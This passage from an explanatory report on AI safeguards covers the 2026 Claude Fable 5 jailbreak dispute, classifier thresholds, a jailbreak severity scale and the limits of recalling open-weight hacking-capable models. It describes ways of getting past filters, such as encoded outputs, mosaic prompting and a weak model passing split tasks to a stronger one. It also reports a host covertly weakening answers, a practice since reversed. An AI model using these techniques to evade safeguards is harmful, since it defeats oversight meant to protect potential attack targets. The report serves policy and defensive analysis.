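The directive restricted who could use the models. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users lost access at about 10 p.m. The model had been public for only three days, but Anthropic said it had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. A host that wants to exclude some users and keep serving the rest has to know who its users are before an emergency.

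Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend, and the company trained a new classifier over the following two weeks. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government's case comes mostly from what officials said afterwards. Nolan reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Other officials called the controls a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on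 latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a harsher charge from a senior official, who said that the company's handling of vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

Fable 5 differed from other models because officials thought nothing else on the market matched Mythos-level capability, so a hole in its safeguards could expose more than a similar hole elsewhere. Someone who has just learned of one way past a filter cannot yet know what else it gives access to, and the model remains exposed while experts find out. Semafor, a news site, also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

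Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputed that the finding justified a shutdown. It argued that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It suspected that every provider's safeguards were vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough to recall a model, the industry could release almost nothing new.

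Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask.

Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests are good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence of what the same prompts might have found in other code, which officials needed to know on June 12. After two weeks of review with the government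 and Amazon, Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models.

Much of the disagreement depends on τ, the highest acceptable level of the capability. Amazon's result broke closure if Fable 5 was supposed to give no help with finding vulnerabilities, but not if it was supposed to give no more help than other public models. The model had already returned by the time Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should block.

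### What the new classifier fixed

The new classifier targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

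The 99% figure covers one technique, which Anthropic already knew when it trained the classifier. It does not measure how well the classifier would stop a technique that nobody has reported yet. The vulnerabilities themselves can still be found after the patch, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could find them. The patch is useful because it blocks a technique that someone might have extended to Fable 5's stronger abilities.

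The agreement to lift the controls covered more than the classifier. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

### Safety margins and false alarms

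A typical classifier scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the host chooses the threshold at which blocking starts. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of a professional tester's job but dangerous when attackers do them. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign uses include debugging and repairing known flaws. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. They also block many low-risk requests and, by mistake, some benign ones.

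This deliberate overblocking creates a safety margin. The host sets the filter's threshold so that it also blocks requests that are probably, but not clearly, harmless. An attacker who makes a harmful request look slightly more innocent will then probably still trigger the filter, and one who gets just past it is likely to reach only a low-risk task. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any of its earlier models, knowing that this would frustrate users.

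The cost of a margin depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones:

harmful requests blocked = 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless requests blocked = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Only about 1% of the blocked requests are harmful, even though the filter correctly classifies 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones. The host therefore cannot treat every flagged user as an attacker. For half the blocked requests to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

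The filter also misses one harmful request, and an attacker can try again. If every attempt had a separate 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, because a filter may block one approach every time and miss another every time. The host can also notice repeated attempts and close the account. A filter therefore works best when the host also watches for patterns across requests.

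False alarms give a host a strong reason to loosen its filters, and Anthropic soon did so. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, it rewrote the rules that the biology classifier learns from and retrained it. In testing, the retrained classifier sent biology requests to a weaker model about 85% less often, though it still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design there.

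The cybersecurity filter changed more fundamentally. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the successor model released in September is allowed to help users find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for those vulnerabilities. Anthropic thus allowed everyone to use the model for the kind of task that had led to the June suspension. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from allowing a task that the filter used to block, so it does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Anthropic's own and outside tests found no critical-severity jailbreak of the new safeguards, though they may have found less severe ones.

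### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. Suppose a hosted model has a filter that blocks Perl programs and, as a safety margin, questions about Perl error messages. A minor jailbreak reaches only into that margin and might get an error message explained. A narrow harmful jailbreak might produce one type of program, such as scripts for renaming files. A universal jailbreak would work for almost any Perl program. Anthropic considers the Amazon technique, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, to be minor.

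The dispute showed that companies and governments had no common way to judge such findings. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks that the same technique works on.
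- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability depends on how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published method scores high, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores low.

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance when no quick fix is available, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

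Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

On this scale, Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0, since other models could do the same. That result is defensible, but Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it had argued for that conclusion. Also, if several companies' models offer the same dangerous help, a jailbreak of any one of them scores low because it adds little to what the others offer, even though the capability is widely available. The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but a low score does not show that a capability is closed.

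### Tasks that look harmless in parts

Filters also face limits that better training cannot remove. *LLM Censorship* (2023), by David Glukhov and colleagues, argues that filtering outputs by their meaning, rather than their form, cannot be perfect if a model follows instructions well enough. For example, a user could ask for the answer in a code that the filter cannot read. The problem is also sometimes undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer in every case. Computer programs pose this difficulty, because no general method can determine from a program's text everything it will do when it runs.

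The paper also describes mosaic prompting, in which a user splits a forbidden task into permitted parts. Suppose a host blocks requests for complete Perl programs but allows questions about single commands, so that people can maintain old code. Someone who wants a script to rename holiday photographs can ask how Perl lists the files in a folder, how it reads a file's date, and how it changes a file's name. Any Perl manual would contain these answers, and together they are enough to write the script. A filter that blocked all three questions would also block the people maintaining old code.

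These results rule out a perfect filter, but a host may only need to make attacks difficult. The user in this example needs some skill to know which parts to ask for and how to put them together. Another AI model can supply part of that skill. In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that a weaker model with poor safeguards could break up a harmful task, send the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a stronger model, and use the answers to complete the task. The stronger model's filter may not flag any of these requests.

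A host can respond by examining requests together. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Business customers disliked the policy, and Anthropic relaxed it with Fable 5.1. A new system will keep the records in customers' own cloud storage, and until it is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. Without records, attacks through those customers' accounts are presumably harder to reconstruct. Even complete records would miss any parts of a task that the user sent to another company's model.

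*LLM Censorship* concludes that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem and adapt established security methods to it. That means combining several imperfect defences, such as access controls, monitoring and filters, so that if an attacker gets past one, another may still stop them.

### Should a host tell users about a limit?

Fable 5 also launched with a limit on help with frontier AI development. When the system detected a related request, such as one about building infrastructure to train large models, it weakened the answer without notifying the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the limit to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and testing. According to the card's list of methods, quoted by Willison (2026), the system could alter the prompt, use steering vectors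 (changes to the model's activations while it runs), or apply a small amount of extra fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that technical limits would avoid speeding up those most willing to break the rules. Researchers objected within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

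Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within about a day. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms, and Anthropic chose it to release the model quickly. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and software using the model would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that this might cause more false alarms. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

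Hiding a limit has a security benefit, because attackers learn less when they cannot tell which requests triggered a filter. But a hidden limit does more harm than a visible one to the affected users who have done nothing wrong. An engineer who sees a notice can use another tool, but without one may unknowingly build on a weakened answer. Hidden limits can also lead outside testers to conclude that a model lacks an ability when the host is suppressing it.

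The system card disclosed the policy in general terms, but users had no way to tell whether a particular answer had been weakened. A host can tell them without revealing how its filter works. But a notice that another model has answered still helps an attacker search for gaps in the filter, so the host needs a filter that can withstand that search.

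## What can be done once the weights are public?

When a company updates a hosted model, every user gets the new version. A developer cannot change weights that people have already downloaded, so a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. The old version may also remain available, because Hugging Face keeps a history of each model's files and users can request an earlier version unless the developer deletes that history.

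This limits what an edit can achieve. Suppose a developer publishes a model with a dangerous skill, then releases an edited version without it. Someone who wants the skill will take the cheaper of two routes:

cost = min(C_relearn, C_copy)

C_relearn is the cost of restoring the skill to the edited model, and C_copy is the cost of finding a copy of the original. Even if an edit raised C_relearn to millions of dollars, people could still get the skill for the cost of downloading the original, as long as copies were in circulation.

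A developer can also publish a safety classifier alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such external tools trivial to disable.

### How widely copies spread

Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets over 3 million downloads a month, or about 100,000 a day. If a developer took one day to notice a fault in such a model and delete the files, the files would already have been downloaded about 100,000 times. The number of separate copies is lower by an unknown amount, since one company's servers may fetch the same files many times.

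Few models spread that fast. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had less than 5% of gpt-oss's downloads a month after release. But a slow start helps the developer only if the developer acts before anyone shares the files, because one surviving copy is enough to supply everyone else. Moonshot published the weights of a later model, *Kimi K3*, on July 27, 2026. By August 4, Hugging Face storage outside the company's own account already listed weight files from that model.

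Organisations can also run these models privately. A Dell catalogue on Hugging Face lists Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* as compatible with one of Dell's servers, which a customer can install in its own building. Neither Moonshot nor Hugging Face would then see what the customer does with the model.

Modified descendants are harder to track than plain copies. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of models with their safeguards removed, as well as some that people have fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. A descendant usually keeps most of its parent's abilities but often has a new name, and other people can modify it again. None of these models changes when the developer corrects the parent.

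### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Since a correction after publication reaches so few copies, a developer has its best chance to reduce a capability before it uploads the files. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on October 23, 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into a capable assistant or agent. Much of this added training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded.

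*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the security work. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

The company then measured the effect with its own benchmark, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as Node.js and the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing with built-in protections switched on. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked. The table combines Maier's figures with two from the same benchmark that *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its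 hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained about 57 percentage points over Kimi K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18). If the benchmark had only 21 tasks, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce.

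One would expect a small effect if most of the skill comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. An attacker who fully reversed the removal by fine-tuning the released model on security data would gain fewer than ten points.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not promise to make the model bad at hacking. The company said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard sets τ, the highest acceptable level in the definition of closure, relative to what other models can do, so τ rises every time a closed model improves.

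The comparison also leaves out who can use the ability. Leading closed models usually have filters that block much of this work, but nobody can impose filters on people who run K3.1 Pro themselves. An open model can therefore be less capable than the leading closed models and still give many people more help with hacking than they could get before. However, DeepSeek's open model is slightly ahead of K3.1 Pro by Moonshot's own figures, so the release may have added little to what was already free to download. Moonshot also argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that security experts rarely review.

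For twelve days, K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's apps and API, so the company could still change the model for everyone. It had promised the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that they were on Hugging Face. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes instructions for running the model on one's own server.

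### What the UK's tests found

AISI published the first detailed government results on December 8, about five weeks after the weights were released. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks.

AISI tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes the institute's statement that the model refused none of the tasks and that testers did not have to jailbreak or modify it. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) adds that AISI used Kimi through its API and ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. The comparison therefore covers what the two models can do and does not measure how well Anthropic's filters work. The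 table shows how many attempts completed the whole attack.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Doing Life simulates a small company's network with basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete a 23-step path. On average, Kimi reached step 20 and Mythos 5 reached step 19. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network with no password and must break in through a vulnerable website. Zero Energy has no planted route, and security reviewers had found no way to compromise it. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42.

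There were too few attempts to tell which model is better. The ranges also had no human defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company might have noticed and stopped the same attack.

These tests also don't measure what Moonshot's data removal achieved, only how much ability was left. AISI did not report on a version without the removal, and the ranges did not test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot's benchmark measured. Earlier in 2026, TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* described tests in which K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. The strongest closed models succeeded in 20 on average. Repeating that test with K3.1 Pro would give better evidence of the removal's effect than the network ranges can.

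The AISI results are best read as a minimum, because someone with the weights can do everything AISI did through the API and can also fine-tune the model on the material that Moonshot left out. If the limit were "less capable at attacking networks than Mythos 5", K3.1 Pro would fail it even without tampering. It may still meet Moonshot's looser limit, since newer closed models perform better. In either case, AISI's findings arrived too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

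### Removing a model from hosting sites

A developer who regrets a release can delete its own download page or ask hosting sites to remove other people's copies, but the model may remain available. Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, then deleted its models from Hugging Face in August 2024 without a public explanation. Programs that fetched Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway's page stopped working. Another account then uploaded the same files to Hugging Face and labelled them as a mirror with no connection to Runway. Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for image generators, now uses the mirror in its examples. Many users only had to change one address in their code to keep using the model.

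Runway does not appear to have tried to remove the mirror, and the model's licence allowed people to share it, so this was not a test of a determined takedown. A site that wanted to keep a dangerous model off its servers could compute a digital fingerprint of each of the model's weight files and reject any upload that matches. This would catch exact copies, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Casper and colleagues note that sites hosting large numbers of models, such as Hugging Face, can struggle to reliably identify and remove those that break their rules.

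Removal still has some value because it stops new users from finding the model through an ordinary search and keeps companies from installing the faulty version by accident.

### Licence terms

OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that grants perpetual, irrevocable rights. Anyone who follows its terms may keep using and sharing the model, even if OpenAI decides that the release was a mistake. OpenAI could put later versions under a stricter licence, but that would not change anyone's rights to the copies they already have.

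A developer could write a stricter licence from the start. Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence bans certain harmful uses and tells users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A clause like that gives honest companies a reason to install a correction. But to enforce it, the developer has to find out who is running the old version, and it can't see what runs on a private server. Someone who plans to break into computer networks is also unlikely to comply with a licence. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, a licence has much less force against people who never agreed to it.

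### Tracing descendants

A hosting site or an investigator has to recognise a modified copy before acting against it. Casper and colleagues review two kinds of tool that could help.

A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a model. In some watermarks, the software that runs the model nudges its choice of words, so a user can turn the watermark off. Watermarks in the weights are harder to remove. For example, the developer can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern of noise across its weights. But a pattern strong enough to survive further training is also easier for an attacker to notice.

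Heritage inference can link a model to its parent without a mark, because fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only slightly and the child's weights stay statistically similar. Researchers have used such similarities to reconstruct family trees of models and to test whether two models were trained independently. With a good test of this kind, a site could extend a takedown to renamed and fine-tuned copies, which fingerprints would miss.

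Both tools require access to the suspect model. Testing for a noise pattern or a family resemblance requires its weights, and testing for a secret answer requires sending it questions. Neither tool can find a copy on a private server. They would be most useful on public sites, where a developer could also use them to learn which descendants people use most and whom to warn.

### Cloud providers

The largest open models are hard to run, which gives cloud companies some influence. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese-language report, explains why. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. At 16-bit precision, each takes two bytes, so the files take up

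2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes

Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, still far beyond the memory of consumer graphics cards. Most people who want to use the model will therefore need to run it on someone else's computers.

Many users will go through a company that runs the model for them and charges for each request. Like any host, that company can filter requests, close accounts or stop offering the model. If the main providers agreed to drop a dangerous model, casual users would lose their easiest way to run it. Other users rent bare machines from a cloud company and install their own software. The cloud company does not normally inspect what they run, and doing so would worry customers with confidential data. It could instead check the identity of anyone who rents enough hardware for a model of this size.

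These measures would not stop an organisation that buys its own server, and the best-funded attackers can afford one. They would also do little about smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b, which can run on a single data-centre chip. Storing a model is also much cheaper than running it. A 1.4-terabyte file fits on an ordinary external hard drive, so someone who cannot run the model today can keep a copy until suitable hardware gets cheaper.

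### What a legal order can reach

A legal order can only make a person or company do what is in their power. The US directive against Claude Fable 5 worked within hours because Anthropic ran the model. Moonshot could obey an order to stop offering K3.1 Pro and delete its download page, but it could not erase other people's copies.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Although a recall is formally a "request", a provider that ignores one risks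 a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers apply from August 2, 2026.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the finished products built on models. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall means trying to get the system back, take it out of service or disable its use. If the same meanings apply to models, a provider of open weights could withdraw a model fairly well by removing the weights from its own page and asking hosting sites to remove them too. To recall the model, it would mainly have to ask people who had downloaded the weights to delete them.

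Article 93 also applies only to providers. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone who removes them and shares the resulting model would usually not count as a provider, so the recall power would not apply to them, although other laws might if they helped with a crime.

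In the US, the method used against Fable 5 would be poorly suited to public weights. Export rules generally do not cover software that is already public, and a ban on giving a file to foreigners achieves little once they have it. Congress could create a broader emergency power to make American hosting sites and cloud companies drop a named model within hours, which would be quicker than persuading each of them. That power would still not reach private copies or foreign sites that refused to cooperate.

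A government has much more control before the weights are published. In October 2026, according to AsiaOne, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment. If the final rules cover model weights, Chinese authorities could stop a company like Moonshot from putting a strong hacking model online, but the rules would come too late for K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public.

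### Protecting the targets

When nobody can withdraw a capability, defenders can still make it less useful by strengthening whatever it threatens. AISI's results give a rough idea of how much this helps. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three of ten attacks on a network with basic protections, one of ten on an advanced version with up-to-date software and fewer account privileges, and none of twelve on a network with no known weaknesses. Some of that decline comes from the starting point, since the model first had to break into the advanced version from outside. The results still support the advice Faisal reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that organisations should invest in basic security controls now.

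This works better for hacking than for some other dangers, because a company can install a software update much faster than a country can develop and distribute a vaccine. Defences also have to keep pace with the models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have already broken into Zero Energy, and Martin reports that the Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

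## What if the release was partial, or others can reproduce the capability?

A developer can also host a model for only a short list of organisations, as two American companies did in 2026. A partial release keeps copies off private machines, but it doesn't affect what other developers build, and open-weight models with similar hacking skills followed within months.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

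On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to the AI vendor WaveSpeed, more than 40 other organisations received the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, but not for general product development. Anthropic said it did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was worried the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

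In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the roughly 50 initial partners. The programme has since become three access tiers, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines how much capability there was to withhold. It distinguishes finding a flaw from exploit development, which means working out an input that uses a known flaw to break in. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

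The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unaided in a large program. The partial release therefore mainly held back exploit development, because much of the ability to find flaws was already available elsewhere.

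Reports of a Mythos "leak" cover two separate events. The first, according to WaveSpeed, was a set of apparent leaks in late March that revealed the existence of an unreleased model. The second was a later intrusion into the hosted model. Neither account describes anyone copying the weights. Anthropic could shut out the intruders, but after March its rivals knew that such a model existed.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

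In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The model came in three versions, named Sol, Terra and Luna. Before the launch, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. It first gave access to a small group of trusted partners, told the government who they were, and planned to make all three versions generally available within weeks.

Citing The Information, TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration approved customers case by case. It did so after two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, raised concerns. The administration reportedly wanted US intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models. The criteria for approval were unclear.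 *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* adds that approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members for the software they maintain, and gave them months to repair it. The GPT-5.6 preview gave the government a say over each customer, but OpenAI planned for the preview to last only weeks. A few weeks is enough time to test a model and adjust its filters, but not to repair much of the world's software.

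### Copying a model through its answers

A company that cannot get a model's weights can still copy some of what the model does. In distillation, it sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, saves the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar ones. In the simplest version, training minimises

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y|x)]

Here y is the teacher's answer to prompt x, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a student with weights θ gives that answer, and E is the average over all saved answers. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers instead of human-written text. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design. The teacher's host sees only a stream of requests.

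Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Claude through almost 29 million exchanges. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, an assumption made only to give a sense of scale, the total would be 29 billion tokens. That is about a twentieth of the text O'Brien and colleagues used to train their small *Deep Ignorance* models, so it would not be enough to build a leading model from scratch. But it is about 95 times the text they used when they tried to restore biology knowledge by fine-tuning. A company that already had a good base model could use that much material to teach it how a stronger model plans a task, uses tools and recovers from mistakes.

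People disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Hosts could slow the spread of a capability considerably by detecting and blocking suspicious accounts if the US official is right, but they would gain little time if the developers would have made most of the progress anyway.

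A student model can learn only from the answers it gets, so a partial release limits distillation. Outsiders had almost no way to collect answers from Mythos Preview, and Fable 5's classifiers block most answers about exploits. But a rival can still distil general programming skill from models anyone can use, and hacking depends heavily on that skill.

### Building the capability again

Other developers can also reach the same capability through their own research. Knowing that someone has succeeded makes this easier, because a company can justify spending more on a goal it knows is achievable.

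Developers sometimes reach similar capabilities at nearly the same time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both appeared in April 2026, and AISI counts both models' results among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. A few weeks is too short to train such a model in response to an announcement, so the two companies must have been working in parallel. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI would still have had GPT-5.5.

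Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3, whose weights are public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing had given defenders a head start, but that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They also cite an assessment by the US government's CAISI that ranked GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

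### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open-weight model, and then comparing their release dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the matching closed model

The answer depends on what "did as well" means. For its July estimate, AISI used 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. Someone with a technical background could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 typically need more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

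Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on a single scale instead. Its general index, which the cybersecurity version adapts, gives every model an ability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then looks for the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. This lets researchers compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the cybersecurity index to compare GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The table shows that result beside AISI's results, including its December comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5.

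| Test | Open-weight model | Matching closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 5 months |

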